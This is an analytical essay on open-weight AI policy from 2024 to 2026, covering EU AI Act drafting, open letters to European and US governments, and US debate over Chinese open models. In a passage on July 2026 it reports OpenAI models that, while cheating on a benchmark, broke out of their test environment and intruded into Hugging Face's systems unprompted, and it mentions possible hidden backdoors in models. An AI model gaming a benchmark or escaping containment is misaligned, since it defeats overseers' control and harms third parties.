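Newsom signed her next attempt, AB 853, in October 2025. Starting in January 2027, it forbids sites that offer model weights or source code for download from knowingly hosting a generative system that does not add the disclosures required by California's AI transparency law. Unlike SB 53, which imposes duties on a few rich developers, this rule can affect a small project through the site it depends on. The rule is also hard to enforce against people who use open models, because anyone running a downloaded copy can delete the step that adds the disclosure.

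## European letters after the AI Act, 2024 to 2026

European supporters of open models had sought exemptions from the AI Act while it was still a bill. After it entered into force in August 2024, some worked on the detailed guidance for applying it. Others asked governments for support, such as training data, computing power, funding and public contracts.

### Meta's letter about training data

On 19 September 2024, 49 people published *Europe needs regulatory certainty on AI*, an open letter to European policymakers and regulators. Ericsson, the Swedish network-equipment maker whose chief executive signed it, says on its website that Meta coordinated the letter. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg signed, as did executives from Spotify, SAP, Klarna, Pirelli and the steelmaker thyssenkrupp. Yann LeCun also signed, this time under his Meta title. Only six signatories identified themselves as researchers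 or academics without naming a post in a company, trade group or think tank. None of the six organisations behind the July 2023 position paper signed.

The signatories warned that Europe would miss out on open models and on "multimodal" models, which work across text, images and speech. GZERO Media's *Meta and Co. ask EU to sync on AI laws* notes that both were priorities of Meta. Like LAION's signatories in 2023, they argued that open models strengthen sovereignty and mean organisations need not send their data elsewhere. They blamed national data protection authorities for "huge uncertainty" about which data developers may train on. They wanted quick, consistent decisions that would allow training on European data, and a "modern interpretation" of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law.

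Meta had its own dispute with these authorities. In June 2024 it paused training on EU and UK users' public posts after privacy campaigners complained that it had no secure legal basis for this. Max Schrems, whose organisation had filed the complaints, nevertheless told Meyer (2024), in *Mark Zuckerberg says Europe needs more consistent AI regulation*, that Meta was "absolutely right" that the authorities had conflicting views. He added that some of their guidance reflected a misunderstanding of how language models work. The complaint about inconsistency was therefore well founded, though the signatories didn't name any decision or authority.

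Its connection with open models is much weaker. The GDPR applies to personal data whether or not the developer publishes the weights, so a closed developer faces the same uncertainty. Nils Rauer, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Let data be used to train AI, EU urged*, pointed out that the signatories were not challenging the AI Act. A ban on training with Europeans' posts also doesn't stop a company from offering its models in Europe. X had also stopped using such data and LinkedIn had never tried to, yet both kept their AI features available there. Meta held its assistant back because it thought a model that didn't know European idioms and culture wasn't worth releasing. More European data would probably improve such a model, but the signatories didn't estimate how much.

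The European Commission replied that it was stepping up its support for AI innovation. It expected the next justice commissioner to ensure that data protection law met both commercial and law enforcement needs, according to OODA Loop. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, adopted a common opinion on AI models that partly provided the consistency the signatories wanted. However, the Irish authority had requested that opinion in early September, before the letter came out. Meta began training on the public posts of adults in the EU in May 2025.

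### Acceptable-use policies in the Code of Practice

The AI Act provides for a code of practice that spells out the duties of developers of general-purpose models. Signing is voluntary, but developers who sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. The AI Office chose independent experts to write the code, including Yoshua Bengio and Rishi Bommasani, and hundreds of people from companies, universities and civil society commented on the drafts. In August 2024, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) applied to take part.

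The first draft, of 14 November 2024, required developers to publish an acceptable-use policy, according to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks regulation. Such a policy tells users what they may and may not do with a model. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) listed ten elements that a policy should contain, including an explanation of any monitoring, a procedure for warning users and criteria for closing their accounts. Unlike a company that runs its model as an online service, a developer that publishes weights can't do all of this.

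A free licence can't contain a policy that bans particular uses without ceasing to be free. The OSI's definition of open-source software excludes licences that discriminate against a field of activity, so a licence that permits research but bans surveillance doesn't qualify. COMMUNIA (2025), an association that campaigns for the public domain, made the same point about a ban on copyright-infringing uses. A developer who added one could lose the open-source status on which the AI Act's lighter duties depend. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines are slightly more permissive than the OSI's definition on this point.

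| Version of the code | Acceptable-use policy | Copyright-infringing uses |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Required | Larger developers encouraged to seek promises from companies that build on their models |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Required, except for open models without systemic risk | All developers must prohibit them |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Optional for everyone | Developers must prohibit them, unless the model has a free licence |
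| Final code, July 2025 | Optional for everyone | Open-source developers only have to warn users in the documentation |

The Open Source Initiative says the earlier drafts would have forced developers to choose between following the code and being open source. This is only partly right about the second draft, which already exempted ordinary open models from the acceptable-use policy, so only the copyright ban still conflicted with being open source. Developers of open models with systemic risk faced both the policy requirement and the ban.

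The OSI had objected to the first draft through the official feedback process. It saw no improvement in the second, so it joined like-minded organisations in a letter to the experts chairing the work. The third draft was published on 11 March 2025. In its transparency section, Oliver and Bommasani (2025) let a developer state that it had no acceptable-use policy, and write "N/A" under permitted uses if its licence ruled out such limits. In the copyright section, Peukert and Castets-Renard (2025) exempted models under free licences from the ban. Both changes matched the OSI's complaint. COMMUNIA's *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) confirms that the exemption remained in the final code.

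The evidence of influence is stronger here than for most letters on open models, because the request was precise and the wording changed soon afterwards. But the OSI is also the main source for this account, and many others gave feedback on the drafts. The chairs received 336 submissions on the second draft, according to the opening statement of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). According to Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, the company had also called some of the requirements on open models redundant. COMMUNIA's *Our analysis of the 1st draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* (2024) reports that participants at a working group meeting on the first draft argued that open-source projects often lack a stable group of maintainers and so can't follow long-term compliance policies.

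The letter more likely influenced the exemption from the copyright ban than the change to acceptable-use policies. Jordan, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) staff member who claims to have created the Act's exemption, wrote on the OSI's forum that an exemption for open-source systems alone would have been enough, but the chairs made acceptable-use policies optional for closed models as well. They described the third draft as an effort to simplify the code, which may explain that change without the letter. The exemption from the copyright ban applies only to free licences, so it fits the OSI's request more closely.

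#### Taking part compared with writing letters

Participants in the drafting saw each version while the drafters could still change it, and could raise objections to a single measure with them directly. Signatories of a public letter often have to guess what officials are working on. But the OSI says that taking part achieved nothing on this point until it also wrote a letter. That letter went to the drafters and concerned one specific conflict, so it was more like the request that eight organisations sent to Parliament's rapporteurs in April 2023 than a general appeal such as Meta's.

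Other participants combined the two methods with mixed results. In January 2025 a coalition of rights holders wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, complaining that the second draft fell short despite their "constructive engagement". IMPALA's *Coalition of rightholder organisations share serious concerns about the 2nd draft* (2025) reproduces the letter. The rights holders later got a firmer commitment from developers to respect machine-readable opt-outs from data mining, which COMMUNIA had also requested, but the final code dropped the checks on datasets bought from third parties. According to CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), civil-society groups also wrote to Virkkunen in March, objecting that the third draft had moved risks to fundamental rights into a list that developers could ignore.

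Taking part is also expensive. The *2025 Annual Report* of the Open Source Initiative (OSI) lists about $378,000 in spending on policy and standards, against total revenue of $667,000. That spending also covered work on other laws, including one on cybersecurity. Few volunteer projects could afford that much, whereas signing somebody else's letter costs almost nothing. The report exaggerates the result in crediting the OSI with helping to keep public-interest AI research "legally viable across Europe", since the code was voluntary and developers who refused to sign it could show compliance in other ways.

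### Letters asking for delay, and the Digital Omnibus

On 3 July 2025, executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked Commission President Ursula von der Leyen for a two-year "clock-stop" on the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The Commission refused within days, and the duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August as planned.

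The companies later got part of what they wanted. On 19 November the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that became law in July 2026. A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the deal negotiators reached that May. The duties for most high-risk systems moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. These delays were 16 and 12 months rather than two years. The timetable for general-purpose models did not change.

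The executives were not solely responsible for the partial delay. According to A&O Shearman, many people already considered the August 2026 date unrealistic when the Commission made its proposal. The Commission had originally wanted the new dates to depend on whether companies had the standards and guidance they needed, which suggests that a lack of readiness was a large part of the problem.

The delay matters little to developers who only publish an open model's weights, because the high-risk duties fall mainly on whoever builds a high-risk system. The extra time mostly helps companies that build such systems, such as one that wants to use an open model to screen job applicants.

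One addition to the AI Act could make compliance harder for some open-source developers. From 2 December 2026, the Act bans AI systems for making sexual abuse material involving children or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban also covers a system that could foreseeably produce such material "without significant technical modification" if its provider has not built in adequate safeguards. The Act's open-source exemption does not apply to prohibited systems. If regulators don't count deleting a safety filter as a significant modification, providers of downloadable image generators will have to show that a filter users can delete is still an adequate safeguard.

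### The sovereignty letter of November 2025

On 13 November 2025, Mozilla and 44 other organisations published an open letter to President Macron, Chancellor Merz and von der Leyen, asking Europe's leaders to fund, buy and use open-source AI. Five days later, Berlin hosted the Summit on European Digital Sovereignty, a German-French meeting about Europe's dependence on foreign technology.

Five of the six organisations behind the July 2023 position paper signed, but GitHub did not. The German AI Association, which had supported LAION's first letter, also signed, as did the model developers Mistral, Black Forest Labs and Kyutai, but not Meta. Some of the 45 signatories are affiliated with each other. Three are Wikimedia organisations, two belong to the Open Knowledge network, and Open Future is a member of COMMUNIA, which signed separately. The list still covers a wider range of interests than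 Meta's, from the software company Red Hat to AlgorithmWatch, which investigates the harms of automated decisions.

None of their five demands is for an exemption from the AI Act, and most build on programmes or reforms that already existed.

| Demand | What the signatories proposed | Existing starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Public purchasing | Tender rules that don't favour proprietary technology | The Commission was already revising EU procurement rules |
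| Funding | Dedicated money for open-source AI, including an EU Sovereign Tech Fund | Germany had a fund of this kind |
| Computing power | Reserved capacity and simpler access for open-source projects | Publicly funded "AI factories" |
| Data | Easier reuse of non-sensitive public data | Common European Data Spaces |
| Skills | Help for public bodies and companies that want to use open-source AI | European Digital Innovation Hubs |

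The signatories wanted a share of the computing power that governments were already paying for, rather than the new supercomputers that LAION had requested in 2023. This was cheaper and easier to grant. But they didn't say how much capacity to reserve or how large the fund should be, so even a very small programme could meet their request.

All the member states signed the summit's declaration, but the letter probably had little effect on its text. Austria had initiated the declaration, and representatives of every member state began discussing it in Vienna on 12 September, two months before the letter, according to the Council of the EU (2025). The *Declaration for European Digital Sovereignty* defines sovereignty partly as the ability of governments "to freely choose their own solutions". The letter's signatories shared that aim, but a government could also pursue it by buying closed systems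 from European suppliers. The declaration is not legally binding, as MLex's *Digital sovereignty declaration signed by all EU member states* (2025) notes, so it couldn't by itself create a fund or change the rules for tenders.

Some signatories were also working on procurement and funding through other channels. The OSI submitted comments on the procurement reform and met Commission officials in person, and it separately backed a proposal for a European fund modelled on Germany's. If the Commission adopts either idea, the letter will be only one of several possible causes. Open Future's *Open letter calls for EU to use open source AI* describes the letter as "a first step in a broader discussion".

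Public money also makes the definition of open source more important. Mozilla and its co-signatories define it as technology that anyone is free to use, inspect, adapt and share, which would exclude Meta's Llama models because of their licence. Jordan complained on the OSI's forum that a large technology company, evidently Meta, had been telling lawmakers that open weights are enough for a model to count as open source. Jordan thought this appealed to lawmakers because it removed their difficult questions about training data. An official who accepted this looser definition could spend a budget for open-source AI on models whose training data nobody outside the company can inspect.

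## The July 2026 letters to the US government on open-weight models

While European supporters of open models were asking for funding and public contracts, the success of a Chinese model revived talk of restrictions in Washington. Two groups of companies responded with letters on 22 and 24 July 2026. Earlier campaigners had mostly defended models that American and European developers wanted to release. By 2026 many of the best open models came from China, and American companies that used them or sold the chips to run them had begun defending open models too.

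### The days before the letters

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released the open-weight model Kimi K3 on 16 July. Fortune (2026) ranks it among the most capable models in the world. It beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on coding tests, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*, and it cost far less to use.

On 20 July Axios described several attempts inside the Trump administration to restrict foreign open models, according to a summary by the marketing news site PPC Land. The Commerce Department had considered putting Chinese AI laboratories on its Entity List, a trade blacklist that would have blocked American access to them without a licence. The White House had considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials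 who feared stifling innovation had stopped each plan, but by July some of them had left, and K3 had strengthened the case for limits. One source expected a slower and more durable approach than a ban, using procurement rules, threats of blacklisting and public pressure.

The signatories were opposing a range of possible measures. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* lists trade block-lists, security warnings and an executive order among the measures reportedly under discussion. A White House official dismissed reports of a ban as "baseless speculation" and told reporters that nobody had seriously discussed a blanket ban.

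The same month, OpenAI lost control of some of its models during an internal test. While trying to cheat on a benchmark, the models broke out of their test environment, exploited an unknown software flaw and entered Hugging Face's production systems, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reports. Nobody had instructed them to do this, according to the Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). On 23 July two members of the House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down" (Tech Policy Press (2026)). No open developer could meet that requirement if it covered copies on other people's computers, a problem California's legislature had also faced with SB 1047. The companies that wrote on 24 July did not mention the bill.

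On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology chief, accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Fable 5, meaning training K3 on Fable 5's outputs. He also alleged that Moonshot had used Nvidia servers that American export rules barred it from buying. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on companies that steal American intellectual property.

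### The Little Tech Association's letter

That same Wednesday, nearly 200 start-ups and other organisations wrote to President Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Kratsios through the newly formed Little Tech Association. The two best-known signatories were Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, and Proton, a Swiss company that sells encrypted email.

The signatories argued that American leadership depends on both strong American open models and developers' freedom to use existing open models (华侨网's *美國近200家初創企業聯名上書特朗普*, 2026). They warned that a ban would make American start-ups less competitive and would not stop Chinese models from spreading in other markets (The Standard's *Nearly 200 US startups urge Trump administration not to ban Chinese open*). They proposed targeted safeguards instead. The association's director, Harry Godfrey, wanted "a scalpel rather than a sledgehammer",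 meaning the lightest rules that would address real security concerns without raising costs or blocking access.

The signatories were almost certainly right that Chinese models would keep spreading, since an American law can't stop a developer in Jakarta from downloading K3. But this is a weak objection to a ban with a narrower purpose. An official worried about hidden flaws in American banks' software could want those banks to stop using Chinese models even if Indonesian developers kept using them.

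Their point about cost is also sound, though one member overstated it. Suhail Doshi, who founded the start-up Particle, predicted "hundreds of companies that instantly die" because everyone would have to buy from Anthropic. He overlooked the open models from American and European developers, including Google's Gemma and those from Mistral. Some start-ups could switch to one of these in a few days. Others would lose the work they had put into fine-tuning a Chinese model, and many would end up with a weaker or more expensive product.

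Estimates of how much American companies rely on Chinese models vary widely depending on what they count. 华侨网 reports that Chinese models process nearly 60% of the text American companies send through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many competing models. But developers who compare prices are especially likely to use such a service. PPC Land cites a 4% share for DeepSeek of traffic to AI platforms in June 2026. That figure covers only one Chinese company and is a poor guide to the use of models that businesses run on their own machines. Chinese models clearly matter to American developers who shop on price, but neither figure shows how many companies depend on them.

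The letter was also useful to Beijing. On 12 August, *Why Chinese open-source AI models are indispensable to U.S. tech players* (2026), in People's Daily, called it a vote of confidence in China's open-source AI. The start-ups' praise was more limited, since they had wanted to keep a cheap option while the United States built its own open models.

### The companies' case for open weights

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* came out two days later, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted it in his first post on X. The companies wrote in much more general terms than the start-ups and, as Shepard (2026) points out, did not mention China or Moonshot. They began with the history of open-source software, which now runs most of the internet, and argued that the United States should judge its progress in AI by how widely people use the technology rather than by its best model.

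#### Access, competition and control

The signatories first argued that open weights widen access to AI. A university or small business can build on an advanced model without training its own, and save the most expensive models for the hardest problems. For example, DoorDash, which signed the letter, plans to keep its most sensitive tasks with an American provider and move routine analysis to Chinese open-weight models because they are much cheaper, according to Fortune (2026).

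They also expected open weights to increase competition among model developers and among companies that sell chips, cloud services and applications. In 2024 NTIA doubted that open models would much reduce the dominance of the few companies at the frontier. K3 is evidence against that view, since a free model came close enough to the best American ones to put pressure on their prices. But K3 came from a Chinese company, so it is a stronger argument for keeping Chinese models available than for the American open ecosystem the signatories hoped for.

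Their third argument was that open models give customers control over the technology they use. An organisation that runs its own copy of a model can keep its data in-house, adapt the model and avoid being tied to one supplier. The signatories could have cited what happened in June, when the Trump administration effectively forced Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market over security concerns (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*). Customers who had built products on Fable lost access to it. A downloaded model can't be withdrawn in this way, although a company would still legally have to stop using it if the government banned it.

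#### Risk and safety

The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers cannot control released weights and modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". Few earlier letters were as frank about the risks. But the only threat they discussed was hacking, and they argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They did not mention biological weapons, which NTIA and the supporters of SB 1047 had considered among the most serious dangers.

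They also argued that openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security". Closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't see, and if everyone depends on a few of them, one failure can affect everybody. With open models, many researchers can look for faults and develop safeguards. Mozilla's signatories made a similar argument in 2023, and the same objection applies: finding a fault in a released model does not remove it from copies people already have.

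The signatories also wanted protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". This would put the burden of proof on governments, although NTIA had warned in 2024 that the evidence might come only after a dangerous release.

#### What they asked for

The companies asked policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, avoid premature restrictions, and not treat ordinary distillation as theft. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, found the defence of distillation the only surprising part of the letter.

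The companies left China out of their letter, which made it easier to sign but weaker as a defence of K3. The government could ban American businesses from using Chinese models, fund American open models and still claim to have followed most of the letter's advice. The start-ups left officials less room to do this because they named the models they wanted to keep.

### From 25 signatories to more than 270

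Microsoft and 24 others signed the launch version. Tom's Hardware noted that none of the 25 sold access to a closed frontier model of its own, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among them. OpenAI's Sam Altman said he was glad to see support for open-weight models. State of AI called this a mild comment on a letter he had chosen not to sign.

OpenAI signed almost at once, and Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), dated 24 July, counted it among 32 signatories. Google had joined by late on 25 July, American time, when the Chinese technology site IT之家 counted 50 in *谷歌、AMD、Cloudflare等公司加入，签署支持AI开源模型发展公开信组织增至50家* (2026). Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor, followed on 27 July. PPC Land's count of 77 comes from about the same time, though PPC Land wrongly gives it as the number at launch. Willison counted 235 on 2 August, and Microsoft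 announced more than 270 the next day.

Not all of the later supporters endorsed the whole letter. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, supported its broad direction but said some parts needed further definition, according to State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026). Google's Sundar Pichai stressed how much the company had gained from open source. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, added that people had downloaded its open Gemma models more than 300 million times (Webull).

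### What the signatories stood to gain

The table sorts the original 25 by their main interest in open models, with examples of organisations that signed later.

| Main interest | Signed at launch | Examples of later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Selling chips and computers | Nvidia, Dell Technologies | AMD, Intel, Cisco, Lenovo |
| Cloud, hosting and testing services | Microsoft, Hugging Face, Arena | Amazon, CoreWeave, Cloudflare, Together AI |
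| Developing open models | Arcee AI, Black Forest Labs, IBM, Meta, Mistral, Reflection | Google, OpenAI, Cohere, Nous Research |
| Investing in start-ups | Andreessen Horowitz, Emergence Capital, Y Combinator | ARK Invest, General Catalyst |
| Using models in their own products or work | Box, CrowdStrike, Mariana Minerals, Palantir, Perplexity, Replit, ServiceNow, Telnyx | DoorDash, Uber, Spotify, Siemens |
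| Non-profits and associations | American Innovators Network, The Linux Foundation, Mozilla | EleutherAI, Open Compute Project Foundation |

Some companies belong in several rows. Microsoft rents out computing power, resells OpenAI's closed models and releases small open models of its own. Google and OpenAI develop open models but earn much more from closed ones.

Nvidia has the clearest interest, because every company that runs its own model needs chips. Forlini adds that the largest closed developers are designing their own chips to depend less on Nvidia, so users of open models could become more important customers. Replit, which builds its coding service on other companies' models, gains from lower prices. Its president, Michele Catasta, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure" and that K3 was "pretty exceptional" at design.

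It is harder to explain why OpenAI and Google signed, since both might sell more if Washington shut out cheap Chinese competitors. Signing against that interest could be evidence that the arguments persuaded them, but it committed them to little, because the letter doesn't ask closed developers to publish anything. Forlini suggests another motive for OpenAI, which had to work "very closely with the government" before it released GPT-5.6 Sol. A company in that position has reason to oppose giving officials any new power to decide which models people may use.

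The coalition's makeup had changed a great deal since 2023. Nearly all the individuals who signed LAION's first letter were academics, but no university appears on the 2026 list. Of the six organisations behind the July 2023 position paper on the AI Act, GitHub, Hugging Face and EleutherAI signed in 2026, while Creative Commons, LAION and Open Future did not. The Open Source Initiative didn't sign either, though it published its own case against restrictions that week.

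### Whether defenders need open models

The break-in at Hugging Face is the best evidence for the claim about cyber-defence. Axios reports that when the company tried to analyse the records of the attack, commercial closed models refused because of security concerns. Hugging Face instead used open models that it could run itself. Anyone investigating an attack has to handle malicious code, and a closed model's filters may not distinguish the victim from the attacker. The victim also has little time to ask for an exception and may not want to send its records to another company.

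This supports a narrower claim than the letter's, though. The signatories argued that defenders need capabilities comparable to those of attackers. Hugging Face needed a model that would read its logs without refusing, and reading logs is a different and probably easier task than finding and exploiting an unknown flaw. Its experience does not show that the most capable models should be open. Closed developers could solve the same problem by offering vetted security teams a version with fewer refusals, although the developers would then decide who counts as a defender.

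The models that attacked Hugging Face were closed, which supports the signatories' warning that such models are not "inherently safe". But the attack is also a reason for caution about open releases. OpenAI alone controlled the models and could stop running them. If a developer had published the weights of a model with the same abilities, any criminal group with enough computing power could have used it to attack Hugging Face, and nobody could have withdrawn it.

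Equal access may also help defenders less than the signatories assumed. When Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk of automated flaw-finding as low in 2024, they assumed defenders would keep better access to the best tools. An open release gives both sides the same tool on the same day. Attackers need only one flaw, while defenders have to find and repair many, then persuade users to install the fixes. However, software companies can run the model on code they haven't released yet, which attackers usually can't see.

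Nvidia continued the argument on 27 July by launching the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose founders include SpaceXAI and Thinking Machines. The alliance calls open models "defensive assets, not liabilities". In its announcement, Nvidia accepts that people can weaken an open model's safeguards or use it for attacks, but says closed systems carry such risks too. It also says the world needs both open and closed models, so the alliance was not asking every developer to publish its weights.

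The argument that open models help defenders is weakest in biology. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while vaccines and other defences would take years even in the best case. A software company, by contrast, can release a fix overnight. Amodei thought it "at least as likely" that open models favour attackers as that they favour defenders, and he wanted tests to settle the question.

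### Whether distillation is ordinary practice

The signatories were right that distillation is routine. Developers use a large model's answers to train a smaller one that costs less to run, or to check a new model's work. A broad ban would disrupt much legitimate research, including research by developers of closed models.

The dispute in July 2026 was about distilling a competitor's closed model without permission. According to Anthropic, distillation takes much less computing power than training from scratch and can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the leading American models. Anthropic bans accounts that distill its models on an industrial scale, but it often can't identify them until they have extracted a lot, and the people responsible use many fake accounts. In June it had told the Senate Banking Committee that Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, was behind the largest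 such operation it knew of.

The signatories allowed for such cases by excluding "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" from their defence, but they didn't explain what makes distillation unlawful. Somebody who distils a model against its supplier's terms of service has broken a contract, but it is much less clear whether they have also stolen intellectual property. Unauthorised distillation is also difficult to detect. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution compared separating it from legitimate requests to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack" (Connecticut Public (2026)). He thought American laboratories could improve their chances by sharing information.

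The accusation against Moonshot is hard to judge from outside. Fable 5 had returned to public use only on 1 July, 15 days before K3 came out. According to 华侨网, Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, said that distillation alone could not have produced a model of K3's quality in so little time. Moonshot's staff joked that training a frontier model in 15 days would deserve a Guinness World Record. These are good reasons to doubt that K3 is mainly a copy of Fable, but they don't rule out that Moonshot used Fable's answers late in training. Fable had also been on the market briefly before the government forced it off in June.

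Even if Kratsios was right, it isn't obvious that the government should stop Americans from using K3. Officials sometimes block goods made with stolen designs so that the thief can't profit from selling them. But Moonshot gives K3's weights away, so a ban would do much of its harm to the companies that downloaded them. The best argument for a ban is that American developers will invest less in research if rivals can copy the results and give them away. But sanctions on Moonshot would punish the conduct more directly, and existing export law covers any illegal purchase of chips.

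The two sides were closer on distillation than their public quarrel suggested. Amodei endorsed the letter's call for "targeted legal and commercial frameworks", but he wanted the government to act firmly against industrial-scale distillation, while the signatories mainly worried that it would act too broadly.

### Anthropic's answer

By 27 July, Anthropic was the only leading AI laboratory that had declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, had accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

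Amodei gave practical reasons for opposing a ban on American businesses using Chinese models. His greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build the world's most powerful AI and use it for military dominance or repression. A ban would not prevent this, because such a government could train its model in secret. His second fear was that criminals or terrorists would misuse a powerful model, but a ban would restrict legitimate American businesses, which are unlikely to be the ones misusing it. He admitted that a ban would protect companies like his own from competition, but said this had never been his goal.

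He also asked for tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment going to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. Testers would look for cyber and biological dangers and for signs that a model might act against its users' or developers' intentions. Less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

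The tests would burden some open developers much more than closed ones, even under identical rules. As with SB 1047, an open model would have to be safe after somebody had removed its safeguards. Amodei suggested that this problem might be solvable, citing research by AE Studio and his company, Anthropic, on training methods that might make open models safer. Anthropic sells only closed models and would benefit if the tests held back open competitors, though its own models would have to pass them too.

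Foreign models pose a further problem because American officials cannot make Moonshot submit a model for testing before it publishes the weights in China. If K3 failed an American test after its release, officials could tell American companies not to use it, but Amodei had just argued that such bans do nothing to stop attackers. He recognised that tests would have to be global to work, and thought China might cooperate against biological weapons because it has the same reason to fear them. But the US government was not ready to go that far. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the White House's voluntary framework left out open models when it appeared in early August.

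Amodei also signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter of 28 July in which 1,324 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter was about the speed of progress at the frontier, not whether developers should publish their weights.

### Senator Cotton's letter

Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas, the chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, asked for a limited ban. His letter to Lutnick was dated 29 July, and his office published it the next day with the press release *Cotton to Lutnick* (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2026). The Defense Department already barred its staff and contractors from using DeepSeek. Cotton (2026) wanted to extend such rules to more Chinese models and to contractors across the government.

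Cotton worried about dependence as well as security. He cited an estimate that nearly 80% of American start-ups build applications on Chinese models, and noted that Airbnb's customer-service chatbot uses Qwen. He also pointed to Cursor, a coding tool whose agent was based on a Kimi model. Defence contractors use Cursor to write military software, and Cotton cited research by the consulting firm Booz Allen that Chinese models write worse and more vulnerable code for American users. He added that the models' makers might have hidden backdoors in them, and that audits offer only limited assurance.

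The Open Source Initiative had argued the week before that anyone, including government evaluators, can examine open weights, and that restrictions would keep Americans from examining Chinese models while everyone else continued to study them. This is a strong argument against banning downloads altogether, but a weaker one against Cotton's proposal, which would still let independent researchers study the models. Cotton is also right that audits have limits. A company can run K3 on a machine with no internet connection and be confident that its data stays there, but testers could easily miss a fault that appears only in response to a rare phrase.

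Cotton did not specify whether the ban would apply only to contractors' government work or to everything they do. The answer would affect signatories such as Microsoft, Dell, IBM and Palantir, which all sell to the federal government. If the ban covered only government work, they could still use Chinese models for other customers. A broader ban would reach a large part of the American technology industry. Cotton mentioned that Microsoft, which published the industry letter on its website, was considering DeepSeek as a cheaper option for one of its Copilot products.

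Cotton also urged Lutnick to "actively nurture an open AI ecosystem" in the United States, so that customers would have an American alternative. The companies had asked for much the same five days earlier. Cotton saw no conflict between that aim and restrictions on Chinese models, and the companies' letter does not directly contradict him.

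## What Washington did after the July 2026 letters

In July, the start-ups had mainly wanted American companies to remain free to use Chinese open models, and by early December 2026 the Trump administration had not stopped them from doing so. But officials had shelved several plans to restrict that use before either letter came out. After the letters, the government moved against Chinese developers in other ways, especially by limiting their access to American chips.

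### What officials had decided by 22 July

On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review of advanced models. Developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, so that officials can measure how well it carries out cyberattacks. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* quotes a clause saying that nothing in that section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Sacks, the outside White House adviser, had pushed for the clause. The clause covers publishing models as well as developing them, so supporters of open models had this assurance seven weeks before the letters.

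Technology executives had helped soften the order without an open letter. Trump was due to sign an earlier version on 21 May but called off the signing at the last minute. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule*, from the think tank CSIS, attributes the cancellation to doubts among Trump and his advisers and to opposition from the executives. A leaked draft had given the government 90 days with each model instead of 30.

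The clause limited only the powers created by that section of the order. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export-control law to make Anthropic cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to a letter from five Democratic senators (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Officials who wanted to use the same power against an open model would have to act before its release.

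A plan to blacklist Chinese companies had also stalled. In 2025 an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List. Reuters reported on 17 June 2026 that the administration had held off because it was wary of escalating tensions with Beijing (cited in Stan 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*).

A listing might not have kept Americans from using DeepSeek. The Entity List requires American suppliers to get a licence before selling to a listed company, and someone who downloads free weights isn't selling the developer anything. But sources who spoke to Axios expected a listing to cut off American access in practice. The senators mention a Chinese AI laboratory already on the list whose share price roughly doubled after the government forced Anthropic's models offline.

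The Commerce Department drafted its rules on Chinese open models before the campaign against them began. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), the department circulated the draft within the administration in the summer of 2025, relying on its powers to secure American supply chains. Officials stopped it, along with the other restrictions under discussion that year. Axios published this on 20 July 2026, two days before the start-ups sent their letter, so neither letter can have stopped the draft.

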